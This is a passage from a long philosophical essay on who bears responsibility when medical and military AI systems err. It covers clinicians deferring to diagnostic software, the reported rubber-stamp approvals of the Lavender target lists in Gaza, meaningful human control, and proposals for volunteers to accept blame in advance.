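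In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci likewise separates giving evidence-based advice from making decisions in healthcare. A good record at predicting bleeding would justify the doctor in accepting the program's estimate of the risk, but not in letting it decide whether the risk is worth taking. If she prescribes the drug only because the program recommended it, she has neglected part of her job, and we can blame her for that.

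### Responsible with only a percentage

Many guidelines say the physician should bear ultimate responsibility when she uses AI. Herrmann and colleagues take this to mean that she must catch the program's errors, and ask how she could do that if the program is a black box.

If a colleague disagrees with a doctor about a mole, the two can compare what they see in it. A black box gives her only a result and, at best, a success rate. The success rate is a reason to believe the result is correct, but it isn't about this mole, so she can't weigh it against the pattern she has noticed.

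She also knows when to distrust her own judgment, such as when she is tired, the images come from a new machine, or the case is unlike anything in the textbooks. She doesn't know when to distrust the program, because she hasn't seen its training data and because programs fail on cases that look easy to people. Herrmann and colleagues cite an image classifier that gave a 99 percent probability that a dragonfly was a manhole cover. Another program classified a patient as having melanoma because of marks a doctor had drawn on the skin. A different camera can also cause errors, even if she can't see the difference in the pictures.

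They conclude that when such a program contradicts her, the conflict may be impossible to resolve rationally, though they accept that she sometimes has evidence the program lacks, such as something she felt when she examined the patient, and that this can justify setting the result aside. Their conclusion goes too far, because a hospital could record how often the program is right when its doctors disagree with it, and she could use that figure to decide whether to order another test. But she couldn't tell from that figure which two of the 300 patients have cancer, so she can't have ultimate responsibility if that means picking out those two.

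Software that shows how it reached a result helps less than one might hope. Some programs produce a heat map, which colors the parts of an image that contributed most to the result. Suppose the map highlights tissue far from the suspected tumor. This could be a bizarre error or a sign of disease that no doctor knows about yet, and the map doesn't show which. Herrmann and colleagues think that finding out is a job for researchers and can hardly be the responsibility of the treating doctor.

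In surgery there may be no time for explanations. One program under development suggests where to put the stitches when a surgeon repairs a heart valve. Another measures the blood supply where the surgeon has just sewn tissue together. Surgeons can't otherwise measure this, so they check their stitches and hope the supply is adequate. It would be strange to hold a surgeon responsible for catching the second program's errors when she has nothing to compare its measurements with.

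Herrmann and colleagues therefore want to limit the physician's responsibility and to define when she has done enough. In *Responsibility beyond design*, Sand, Duran and Jongsma (2021) list duties that could serve this purpose. A physician should know what range of results is reasonable, what kind of data the program processes and what task it is meant for. She should also watch for a decline in its accuracy and in her own skills. She can do all of this without knowing how the program reaches its results. If a radiologist uses a program made for adults on a small child without checking whether it works for children, and it misses a tumor, he is to blame even though he couldn't have known that this result was wrong.

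### The digital tumor board

Oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons often meet as a hospital "tumor board" to discuss a cancer patient and agree on a treatment plan. In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) discuss a digital version for breast cancer, a neural network that scores surgery, radiation and drug treatment and lists similar past patients. They argue that such a system spreads responsibility over more people but doesn't eliminate it. In their view, a gap in responsibility appears only if people handle this spreading badly, for example when everyone waits for someone else to act, like bystanders at an accident.

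Suppose the system recommends surgery for a woman whose poor health makes it dangerous, and the operation harms her. The training data may have included too few women like her, someone may have entered her records incorrectly, or her doctor may have misread the scores. The network may also have reproduced a mistake that doctors used to make, because it learned from their earlier decisions. Even the designers may be unable to tell what caused the error.

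The moral question is who owes her an explanation and whether anyone deserves blame. Much like the radiologist, her doctor may have disagreed with the recommendation but followed it because the system had always been right before. Bleher and Braun ask whether it would be fair to hold only the doctor accountable, since the developers, the company that sold the system and the hospital also contributed.

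The legal question is who must compensate her, and courts are used to considering several parties. In a German hospital, the head physician is legally responsible for the department and the management for staff and equipment, and a patient can also sue the treating doctor personally for malpractice. More than one of them may be liable for the same injury.

Keeping these questions separate prevents some confusion, because the woman can be entitled to compensation even if nobody discovers what caused the error. Diffusion helps explain blame only when several people were at fault, as in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. If nobody was at fault, there is no blame to divide.

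Bleher and Braun describe a case in which no one seems responsible. The system runs correctly and its users interpret its output sensibly, but the historical data were biased, so one group of patients gets worse treatment. They leave open who is to blame. The developers probably are, because they can check whether their system does worse for a group such as older women, and should do so before selling it.

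Their practical advice is to give people ways to monitor the system, involve patients in its design, and set up procedures for complaints and for sharing the cost of errors. This is sensible, partly because it gives particular people duties. If a hospital puts someone in charge of checking the tumor board's results and that person never does, the patient can blame that person.

### Reasons to deny the gap

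Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons could leave nobody responsible, but he denies that medical AI could. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) argues that uncertainty is no barrier to responsibility. Doctors can't be certain how a patient will react to a drug, yet they are responsible for prescribing it. Sparrow and Hatherley think a gap in responsibility would require a machine with agency of its own. Without one, the people who design the system and the physicians who use it remain responsible.

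This is consistent with his argument about weapons, where he found a responsibility gap only if the machine acted on ends of its own. A program that sorts tumors into malignant and benign has no ends, so it is more like a stray artillery shell. His real disagreement is with Matthias, who thought unpredictability was enough to create a gap.

Sparrow and Hatherley also discuss a duty to defer to machines that are better than doctors. If doctors have this duty, a doctor who defers must normally answer for doing so but is not to blame.

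Di Nucci reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about delegation. *The Control Paradox* (Di Nucci, 2020) describes how people introduce new technologies to improve their control over a task and then fear that machines are taking control away. His 2016 guest post, *Are drones out of control?*, argued that delegating tasks to drones is ordinary and can increase control over the mission as a whole. The same may be true in a hospital, where a radiologist who defers to an autonomous system understands less about each diagnosis but has fewer patients with an undetected cancer.

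Di Nucci thinks delegating a decision doesn't reduce responsibility for it. Lang and colleagues illustrate this view with a hospital where a computer distributes scarce resources by a lottery weighted for fairness. But they think the radiologist's case is different. The hospital staff had already decided to leave the distribution to chance, and the computer only carried out their decision, whereas the radiologist used the program to help him decide. Since that decision was a collaboration, Lang and colleagues find it strange that he should bear all the responsibility merely because the program can't bear any.

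They are right that nobody should take on another contributor's share of blame just because that contributor is a machine, but this doesn't refute Di Nucci. If a senior doctor lets a competent junior read an X-ray and the junior carelessly misses a tumor, the junior is to blame, but the senior doctor still has to explain why she trusted him. If a program misses the tumor instead, no junior is to blame, and she has the same duty to explain why she trusted it. Di Nucci's principle guarantees that someone is answerable for delegating. Whether that person is also to blame depends on whether delegating was reasonable.

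*Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026) reports interviews with doctors and nurses about AI that acts more independently. Both groups expected to remain responsible, and one physician said, "I can't really say, 'The AI did it, not me.'" In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), patients wanted an identifiable physician to be responsible for decisions. The physicians agreed, but pointed out that they don't control how the software is designed. These attitudes make it likely that someone will answer to the patient, but they don't show that it would be fair to blame a physician for a defect she couldn't detect.

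Other critics argue that there is no responsibility to assign, because a doctor who meets the standard of care has done nothing wrong. Lang and colleagues compare this standard with quality control in factories. A buyer may accept a batch with up to 2.5 percent defective items, and American regulators set similar limits for surgical gloves. By analogy, a program that diagnoses cancer correctly 97.5 percent of the time could be good enough, and nobody would have done wrong when it made an error.

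This is a good defense of the radiologist, provided that the standard allowed him to skip the biopsy, but it doesn't defend whoever set the limit. A patient's widow can reasonably ask why 2.5 percent was acceptable when another program might have missed only 1 percent, or whether the errors mostly affected patients like her husband. Officials and hospital managers should be able to answer her, and they are at fault if they never considered these questions.

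### Systems that act without a clinician

In all these cases, a doctor had the chance to question the program's result. Bleher and Braun ask who would be responsible if a highly automated system gave medical advice directly to a patient and harmed her, and whether she might be at fault for following it. It would be harsh to blame her, since she probably has no way to check the advice and went to the system because she needed help.

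Matthias's argument is stronger for an automated clinic than for decision support. The radiologist looked at the X-ray, formed an opinion and could have acted on it. In the clinic, perhaps nobody looks at the patient's images, so nobody is in a position to doubt the result. The family also gets less of an explanation, because the clinic's manager can only tell them how the program performs in general, whereas the radiologist can tell them what he saw and why he deferred to the program.

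In other ways, responsibility is easier to assign without a clinician. No doctor has to decide whether to defer to the system, so there is no dispute about whether she should have trusted her own judgment, and the company can't blame her. Under Di Nucci's principle, whoever decided to let the system treat patients alone is responsible. That person has delegated a whole class of cases at once and has to justify the error rate for all of them.

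The appeal to the standard of care is weaker, because that standard describes what a competent clinician would do. An automated clinic needs a different standard, which should compare it with the care its patients would otherwise have had. A program that misses one cancer in ten may be much better than nothing in a region without a pathologist, but it could be indefensible in a city with good hospitals.

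Porter (2021), a thesis on autonomous systems, focuses on harms that nobody foresaw, where people seem to lack both control and knowledge. Missed cancers are foreseen if they occur at the rate that testing predicted, but a new failure might not be. Suppose a clinic replaces its camera and the program begins to miss tumors it used to find. A radiologist who still reads the images might notice the change within weeks. In an automated clinic, the errors could continue until patients fell ill, unless someone were assigned to recheck a sample of the results. If the managers assigned nobody, they are to blame for the cancers that the checks would have caught.

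## Does human approval of each decision keep a person responsible?

The usual remedy for an unsupervised machine is to make a person approve each decision. A clinician approves a diagnosis before anyone treats the patient, or an operator confirms a target before a weapon fires. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop." In a weaker arrangement, a human "on the loop" watches the machine and can stop it, but the machine can act without approval.

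Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine a case in which approval works. Security officers' threat-detection software flags an unarmed man for reasons nobody could have predicted. An officer reviews the video, sees that the man has no weapon, and leaves him alone. If the same software had controlled an autonomous weapon, it might have killed him. Approval worked because the officer had time to look and could see for himself whether the software was right, but many people who approve a machine's decisions have neither the time nor the means to check them.

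### Sparrow's doubts about human oversight

While writing about killer robots, Sparrow contacted the manager of an American project to build a largely robotic army, who insisted that a human operator would approve any decision to open fire. Sparrow accepts that such approval would avoid his dilemma about whom to hold responsible, but only in the short to medium term. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they are fast and can work far from their crews, and requiring human approval sacrifices some of both advantages. Air combat may become too fast for a person to make the decisions. An enemy could also disable an entire force of weapons that need approval by jamming the links to their operators. Once one country has weapons that can fire without approval, every other country has a strong incentive to build them too.

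Predicting that armies will do this doesn't show that it is permissible. A country that drops human approval to win air battles has still given up whatever made its weapons acceptable. But the prediction is a good reason not to treat approval as a lasting solution in war. Hospitals are under less pressure of this kind, because no enemy is jamming their computers and a radiologist can usually take ten more minutes over a scan. Their pressure comes from the number of scans and the cost of paying people to read them.

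Sparrow's second objection applies even when a person makes the final decision. He describes research on a computer that interprets data from a fighter plane's radar and other sensors and shows the pilot moving icons that indicate what each object probably is, whether it is friend or foe, and where it is heading. The pilot decides whether to shoot, but bases that decision on the computer's interpretation. If an icon is wrong, Sparrow doubts that we can still hold the pilot responsible for the result.

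People often act on facts they get from others, as when an artillery officer fires at coordinates from a scout or a doctor treats an infection that a laboratory has identified. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically the same as ordering fire on an unverified report. If so, the pilot's blame depends on whether he had good reason to trust the icons and any chance to check them. A pilot who has two seconds to decide and a well-tested display is not to blame for shooting down a friendly plane that the display showed as hostile, unless another pilot had just told him over the radio that the display was faulty.

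A scout who carelessly reports the wrong coordinates is to blame for the result, as is a junior doctor who carelessly misses a tumor. The comparison with a scout fails if a wrong icon is nobody's fault. In that case, the pilot's approval ensures only that someone can explain why he fired.

### Who approved the targets in Gaza?

The fullest reporting on people approving machine-generated targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed four digital tools that the Israeli military has used there. One tracks mobile phones to monitor evacuations. "The Gospel" generates lists of buildings to attack. "Lavender" rates people by their suspected ties to Palestinian armed groups. According to Democracy Now!, which interviewed the journalist who broke the story, "Where's Daddy?" tracked people the army had marked as targets and helped it strike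 them at home.

That journalist, Yuval Abraham, published his account in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that his sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. According to Abraham's account, quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping permission early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why it had chosen someone or to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Fortune (2024) reported the sources' claim that the system was about 90 percent accurate, but could not verify their account.

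The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. Its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions, and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

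Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the army has not let them examine the systems. The European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed, 2025) nevertheless concluded from the available evidence that the army was using AI to find more targets faster rather than to choose them more carefully. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army doesn't seem to deny using digital technology to generate targets on a large scale. The army's and the officers' accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. These can differ if soldiers break the rules or their superiors stop enforcing them.

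A long list makes careful checking difficult. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour a name, the same officer would need more than 18 years of full-time work. A quick check that the target is a man also catches very few of the likely errors. If 90 percent of the people on the list belonged to armed groups, 3,700 did not, and most of those could have been men.

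Lavender is decision support because a person formally decides on each attack, and the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* also treats it that way. If the officers' account is accurate, commanders chose to let them act on the list without checking it, and the officers did not lose control to a machine they couldn't understand. The commanders are then to blame in the ordinary way for the deaths that proper checks would have prevented. An officer who approved a bombing after 20 seconds also knew how little he had checked. His ignorance excuses him only if his superiors gave him no time or information to do better, and even then he could have refused, as some soldiers at My Lai did.

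Filler warns that machines could turn commanders into "liability-bearing bottlenecks," people who slow the process and take the blame but have no practical power to change the result. A junior officer with a long list of names and 20 seconds for each is close to that position. Senior officers benefit from what Filler calls "moral car washing," because they can say they lacked the knowledge or control to be responsible. When investigators ask who approved a strike, they should therefore also ask who decided how long the approval should take.

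### An American strike in Syria

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reconstructs an attack near the village of Barisha, Syria, in October 2019, on the night American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader. Software from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find people and vehicles in images, detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said the three were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim. After a radio network investigated the case, the military opened a second review but never released the results.

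Here a commander with the authority to refuse made the final decision. We don't know what he saw or how long he had to decide. The software was apparently right that there was a vehicle, but judging whether the people in it were a threat was a separate matter. Yet no one has given Barakat a satisfactory explanation. Human approval made the commander accountable in principle, but that is of little use to a victim when the military doesn't hold him to account.

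In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi also studied the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm to civilians there. Civilian deaths rose after Maven was introduced, though the rise could have had other causes, such as more attacks. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that rely on AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

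### What makes human control meaningful?

Critics of autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control," meaning enough human involvement in a system's decisions to make people responsible for them. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential definition in 2018. A system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

1. **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
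2. **Tracing:** what the system does can be traced to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and recognizes their own moral responsibility for its effects.

They adapted the definition from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that a person is responsible for an act if it came from a process that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. Under the adapted definition, a system can be under control without anyone approving its individual actions. For example, during a war, a mine that detects submarines by sound, like the US Navy's Captor, tracks its commander's reason for laying it, which is to sink enemy submarines. If the two countries sign an armistice and the mine can't be switched off, it no longer tracks the commander's reasons, even though the mine itself hasn't changed.

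The conditions also explain what is wrong with a 20-second approval. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender rated people by their suspected membership in armed groups, so it partly tracked a reason that the laws of war recognize. But an officer who knows only that the target is a man doesn't understand why the machine chose him or how often it is wrong, so the attack can't be traced to that officer's understanding. It may be traceable to someone more senior who knew the error rate and accepted it, and that person is then a better candidate for responsibility than the officer who approved the attack.

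In medicine, tracking often depends on the clinician. The imaginary program that recommended a full dose of blood thinners to a 75-year-old responded to the danger of the clot but not to the patient's fear of the drugs, so the doctor has to take that fear into account. If she signs the recommendation without talking to the patient, she has approved a treatment that the patient's own reasons did not influence.

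Wood and Rebera list several ways in which a person can be in or on the loop and still lack control. The person may not understand the system well enough, may see only some of the steps that lead to a decision, or may be too slow to intervene, as everyone is in high-frequency trading. People also suffer from automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output. Wood and Rebera recommend training soldiers in practical judgment, because a system that correctly identifies a legitimate target can miss a reason for sparing that person. They add that judgment can be treated as a limited resource. The number of approvals therefore matters. An officer who can think about each target when there are five a day will probably start accepting the machine's recommendations when there are five hundred.

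Like Matthias's argument, the definition sets no threshold. It doesn't specify how closely a machine must track human reasons or how well someone must understand the machine. A well-tested weapon whose commander understands it could meet both conditions and still, in rare cases, bomb prisoners through no fault of hers. Meaningful control is therefore a good test of whether someone is answerable for a machine's actions, but a poorer test of whether anyone is guilty.

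### Orders given in advance

If a weapon acts too fast for anyone to approve its decisions, people might make those decisions beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command*, by the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt, proposes an "advance control directive," in which commanders set out, before sending an autonomous system into action, what it may do. Devitt models this on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a person states which treatments doctors should give or withhold if the person later becomes unable to decide.

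The preparation is at least as important as the document. The people who will authorize the system first work with it during its development, in exercises and simulations, to learn how it behaves. They slow the simulation down if the system reacts faster than they can follow, as a missile defense might, and speed it up if the system spends weeks crossing an ocean with little happening. A swarm of drones makes too many decisions at once for people to follow, so it has to be tested against many risks, with the results presented in a form people can understand. The commanders then decide which actions to permit, without time pressure and with advice from experts. Devitt thinks of the resulting directive as a contract. If the system causes an unreasonable harm, investigators can examine what its commanders authorized.

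This is a good reply to Sparrow's argument about speed, because a person can think for a month about a decision that a machine will carry out in a tenth of a second. It also partly answers his argument about communications, because a directive can include an instruction for the weapon to return home if it loses contact. An enemy could then disarm the weapon by jamming the link, so commanders would be tempted to omit that instruction. But if they left it out, the directive would be a record of their choice, and they would have to defend it.

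The comparison with patients is weaker as a moral argument. A patient who refuses a ventilator in advance is deciding about her own body, and her right to do so gives her directive its authority. A commander's directive mostly concerns other people, including civilians who have no say in it. It may be evidence that the commander considered their safety, but it can't replace their consent.

Another difference is that a doctor or relative reads a patient's directive when the time comes. Suppose a woman with advanced cancer has refused all artificial breathing, and then a drug causes an allergic reaction that would wear off in an hour. Her doctor may suspect that she didn't have this situation in mind and look for evidence of what she would have wanted. A machine that follows its directive literally won't detect that the people who wrote it overlooked a situation. A commander can forbid attacks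 on soldiers who surrender, but the order is useless if the machine can't recognize a surrender. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems will be predictable enough to meet legal and ethical concerns, and grants that a contract may not fully explain behavior that nobody anticipated.

Filler also thinks that responsibility moves to an earlier stage as weapons get faster. He compares the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when a negligent collision occurs. The navy relieves her of command because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her. Similarly, a commander who authorizes a system to attack certain kinds of targets within set limits has delegated the attack but not the responsibility for it. This is convincing if the commander set the limits carelessly. But Filler also claims that any accountability gap created by AI results from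 a deliberate or negligent choice by an institution. He doesn't show that careful institutions can never be unlucky, and his own statement that the navy doesn't punish leaders for every failure suggests that they can be.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A clinician who reviews a program's results needs to know how much to trust them, and the program's accuracy can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 patients have a scan and 5 percent of them have the disease. The program flags 90 percent of the patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of those who don't (its specificity).

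| | Program flags | Program clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Does not have it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags (32 percent) are correct. The program wrongly flags a small share of healthy patients, but there are so many healthy patients that false alarms outnumber correct flags by about two to one. Its negative results are much more reliable, because only 5 of the 860 patients it clears have the disease.

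A doctor who accepts every flag will diagnose the disease in 95 healthy patients. A doctor who reviews the flagged scans herself can catch these errors, but she will also make some of her own. If she judges the scans correctly 90 percent of the time and her mistakes are independent of the program's, she will reduce the false alarms from 95 to about 10, but she will also wrongly dismiss four or five patients who have the disease. Although she has done her job well, a lawyer could say in each of those cases that the computer found the disease and she overruled it.

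In a 2025 article in JAMA Health Forum, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers call this sort of position a "superhuman dilemma." Hospitals and the public expect physicians to know exactly when to rely on AI and when to overrule it, and a mistake either way can harm patients. A physician kept in the loop to catch a machine's errors must make none herself, even though the hospital may have bought the machine because doctors make errors.

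The same arithmetic applies to a claim that software for finding enemy fighters is "90 percent accurate." This could mean that 90 percent of the people it flags are fighters, so one in ten is a civilian. It could also mean that the software correctly classifies 90 percent of fighters and 90 percent of civilians. In that case, if 5 percent of the people it examines are fighters, about two-thirds of those it flags are civilians. An officer needs to know which meaning is intended to decide how carefully to check each name.

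### Whom do people blame?

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that jurors are more likely to side against a doctor who overrules a correct program. Michael Bernstein of Brown University led a study in the journal NEJM AI in which participants read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Within each case, the radiologist's error was the same, but the researchers varied whether an AI program had detected the problem. When it had, 72.9 percent of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7 percent in the cancer case. When the program had also missed the brain bleed, half sided with the patient, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liability for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

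The researchers also told some participants in the group where both the program and the radiologist had missed the bleed the program's false omission rate, which is the share of its negative results that are wrong. In the table above, it would be 5 in 860. With this information, support for the patient fell from half to a third. Participants may have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a reliable program must have been hard to see.

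Bernstein's group then tested whether it matters when the doctor consults the program. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* describes an experiment in which 282 people read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency room with sudden neurological symptoms. The program correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which makes bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage. Of the participants told that the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the program's result, 74.7 percent (106 of 142) sided with the patient. The share fell to 52.9 percent (74 of 140) among those told that the radiologist read it alone first and then again with the result. Penn State reports that the study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026.

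The second reading has some bearing on blame, since a doctor who looks twice has taken more care than one who looks once. But *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* doesn't separate the effect of looking twice from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the program's answer. A radiologist who looks only once, but before consulting the program, might get some of the same benefit.

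Both experiments concern missed diagnoses, but Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) studied a choice of treatment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Their participants were 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The researchers included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries consist of laypeople. Everyone read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after her doctor gave her either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. A hospital AI system had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

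| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a typo, since the scale has only seven points. For either dose, each group gave the doctor a higher average rating when the AI had recommended it, but not all the differences are statistically reliable. Among German adults, the AI's support clearly helped only a doctor who gave the standard dose, while among German physicians it clearly helped only one who gave the unusual dose. All the averages are above the middle of the scale, so most groups did not find the doctor wildly unreasonable even for rejecting both the AI's advice and the standard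 dose.

In the 2024 article *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were considerably willing to hold the machine itself morally responsible. They also partly excused the humans who had left the decision to it, whereas mock jurors were harder on a doctor who disagreed with a machine.

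### Do the people who get the blame deserve it?

Some of these reactions are reasonable. A radiologist who sees a flag has been warned, and ignoring a warning can be careless. In the example above, a flag means a 32 percent chance of disease, which is usually high enough to justify a second look, so the mock jurors were right to treat the flag as relevant. But they heard only about one patient whom they knew the radiologist had failed, and not about the false alarms the radiologist had correctly dismissed. Even a doctor who dismisses flags carefully will sometimes dismiss a correct one.

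The effect of disclosing error rates is another reason to be cautious about jurors' verdicts. Learning how reliable the program was gave jurors more evidence, but it couldn't have changed what the radiologist deserved, because the radiologist had done the same thing either way. A verdict that depends on which figures a lawyer presents is an unreliable guide to guilt.

Blaming a weapon is harder to defend. Sparrow thinks punishment requires the ability to suffer, and people's wish to punish a machine doesn't give it that ability. A follower of Strawson could object that people who blame machines are extending the practice of blame rather than making a mistake. But the practice has its own standards. People withdraw blame when they learn that someone was coerced or couldn't have known the danger, and they can also ask whether it makes sense to resent a machine.

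These habits of blame can also weaken human approval. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52 percent of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In another survey, 41 percent of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41 percent wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer to share responsibility. Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to protect doctors who use AI as intended. Without some protection, a radiologist who expects a jury to punish disagreement with the AI has a reason to confirm every flag, and the 95 healthy patients would then get a wrong diagnosis that a doctor had approved.

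## Can responsibility be assumed by volunteers or placed on the machine?

Blame often falls on whoever approved a machine's decision last, even if that person could do little about it. Some philosophers would rather someone openly accepted responsibility, usually before anything goes wrong. Tigard thinks we can also hold the machine responsible, at least in certain ways.

### A blank check for war

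In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything an army does in a war, but they think he overlooked the possibility of a volunteer. A person of high enough standing, such as a general or a defense minister, could sign what they call a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the army's autonomous weapons do. This person would need no causal connection to a killing apart from her agreement, and in return she would enjoy the prestige of her office.

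Champagne and Tonkens support the idea with two comparisons. A patient who consents to surgery accepts its risks and can't complain if one of them occurs despite good care. Someone who takes a job at a university acquires new duties. Neither comparison extends to blame. The patient gives up a complaint about harm to himself, but he isn't to blame for the complications, and the new lecturer is to blame only if she neglects her students.

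The blank check partly answers Sparrow's worry about punishing an officer for something she couldn't control, because she could have declined the post. But she signs only once, before she knows what the weapons will do.

### Accepting responsibility before each weapon is used

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who write on the ethics of military technology, proposed a more demanding version in 2022. They worry that assigning responsibility by rank alone creates scapegoats, so they want the people who design, develop or deploy a weapon to accept responsibility as individuals, knowing that it may do things nobody predicted. They call this a "moral gambit." Nobody may order a person to take the gambit, and the army may not use the weapon unless someone volunteers.

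Taddeo and Blanchard also want the army to set up ethical audits, provide redress for unintended harm the weapon does, and make sure that decision-makers understand the weapon and use it only when necessary. They allow gambits only for weapons that are not meant to kill or permanently injure people, such as those that disable equipment, so they would still forbid Sparrow's aircraft.

The gambit would be hard to keep voluntary. An officer who refuses to sign may hold up an operation and annoy the people who decide on her promotion. An army could formally respect her right to refuse and still make sure somebody always signed.

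Chomanski (2023) raises two further problems in *A Moral Bind?* One is that the person who signs might never face consequences. He imagines Jay, a senior military official who accepts responsibility for a non-lethal weapon that then injures people and wrecks property. Chomanski doubts that anything would happen to Jay, and cites an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first defended the strike as necessary to prevent an attack and later called it a tragic mistake. The defense secretary then approved two generals' recommendation that nobody be punished.

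Chomanski thinks the cause is institutional. According to a 2014 Amnesty International report he quotes, the American military justice system relies heavily on soldiers' own accounts of what they did, and a commander can block a prosecution even when her own judgment might be questioned. Voters and politicians know little about military operations, and in 2010 only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time.

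People controlled the Kabul drone, so the case shows how armies treat ordinary mistakes, not how they would treat mistakes for which someone had accepted responsibility in writing. A signed acceptance might help a little, since investigators would start with a name. But Taddeo and Blanchard rely on armies to run the audits and provide redress, and Chomanski gives good reasons to doubt that armies would do this well.

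The other problem Chomanski raises is that, if the scheme works, officials may become too cautious when they expect blame for harm they cause but not for harm they fail to prevent. His main comparison is with the US Food and Drug Administration. In the early 1980s Henry Miller led the agency's review of a new kind of insulin. His team was ready to approve it after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller got the supervisor's boss to sign while the supervisor was on vacation.

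Soldiers can react in the same way. United Nations peacekeepers stood by in 1995 while Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys near Srebrenica. Chomanski quotes two legal scholars who complained twenty years later that "peacekeepers fear penalties for action rather than for inaction," although peacekeepers' rules by then allowed them to use force to protect civilians. He doesn't claim that fear of blame was the main reason for the inaction at Srebrenica.

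The same fear could make a commander choose human troops over a safer weapon. In the earlier example, human troops would wrongly kill 40 civilians and autonomous weapons would kill 10. A commander who signs for the weapons takes responsibility for 10 deaths. If she sends the troops, she can leave responsibility for wrongful deaths to the soldiers who cause them, but 30 more civilians die. The army could reduce this temptation by asking her to justify whichever choice she makes. That works if her responsibility is to give reasons, but not if she has agreed to accept punishment whenever the weapons go wrong.

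### Can someone volunteer for blame?

Kiener asked in 2022 whether people can make themselves responsible just by saying so. People can change permissions and duties this way. A patient who consents to an operation gives the surgeon permission to perform it, and a person who makes a promise takes on a duty. Philosophers call such an ability a normative power. Kiener assumed for the sake of argument that AI creates responsibility gaps, and asked whether people have a normative power to fill them.

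Kiener rejects the idea that anyone can volunteer for blame, because blame is a response to a fault. If the general who signed the blank check did nothing wrong, her signature doesn't give anyone something to blame her for. If she knowingly approved a defective weapon, she is to blame whether she signed or not. He compares blame to hatred, since a person doesn't deserve to be hated merely because she declares that she does.

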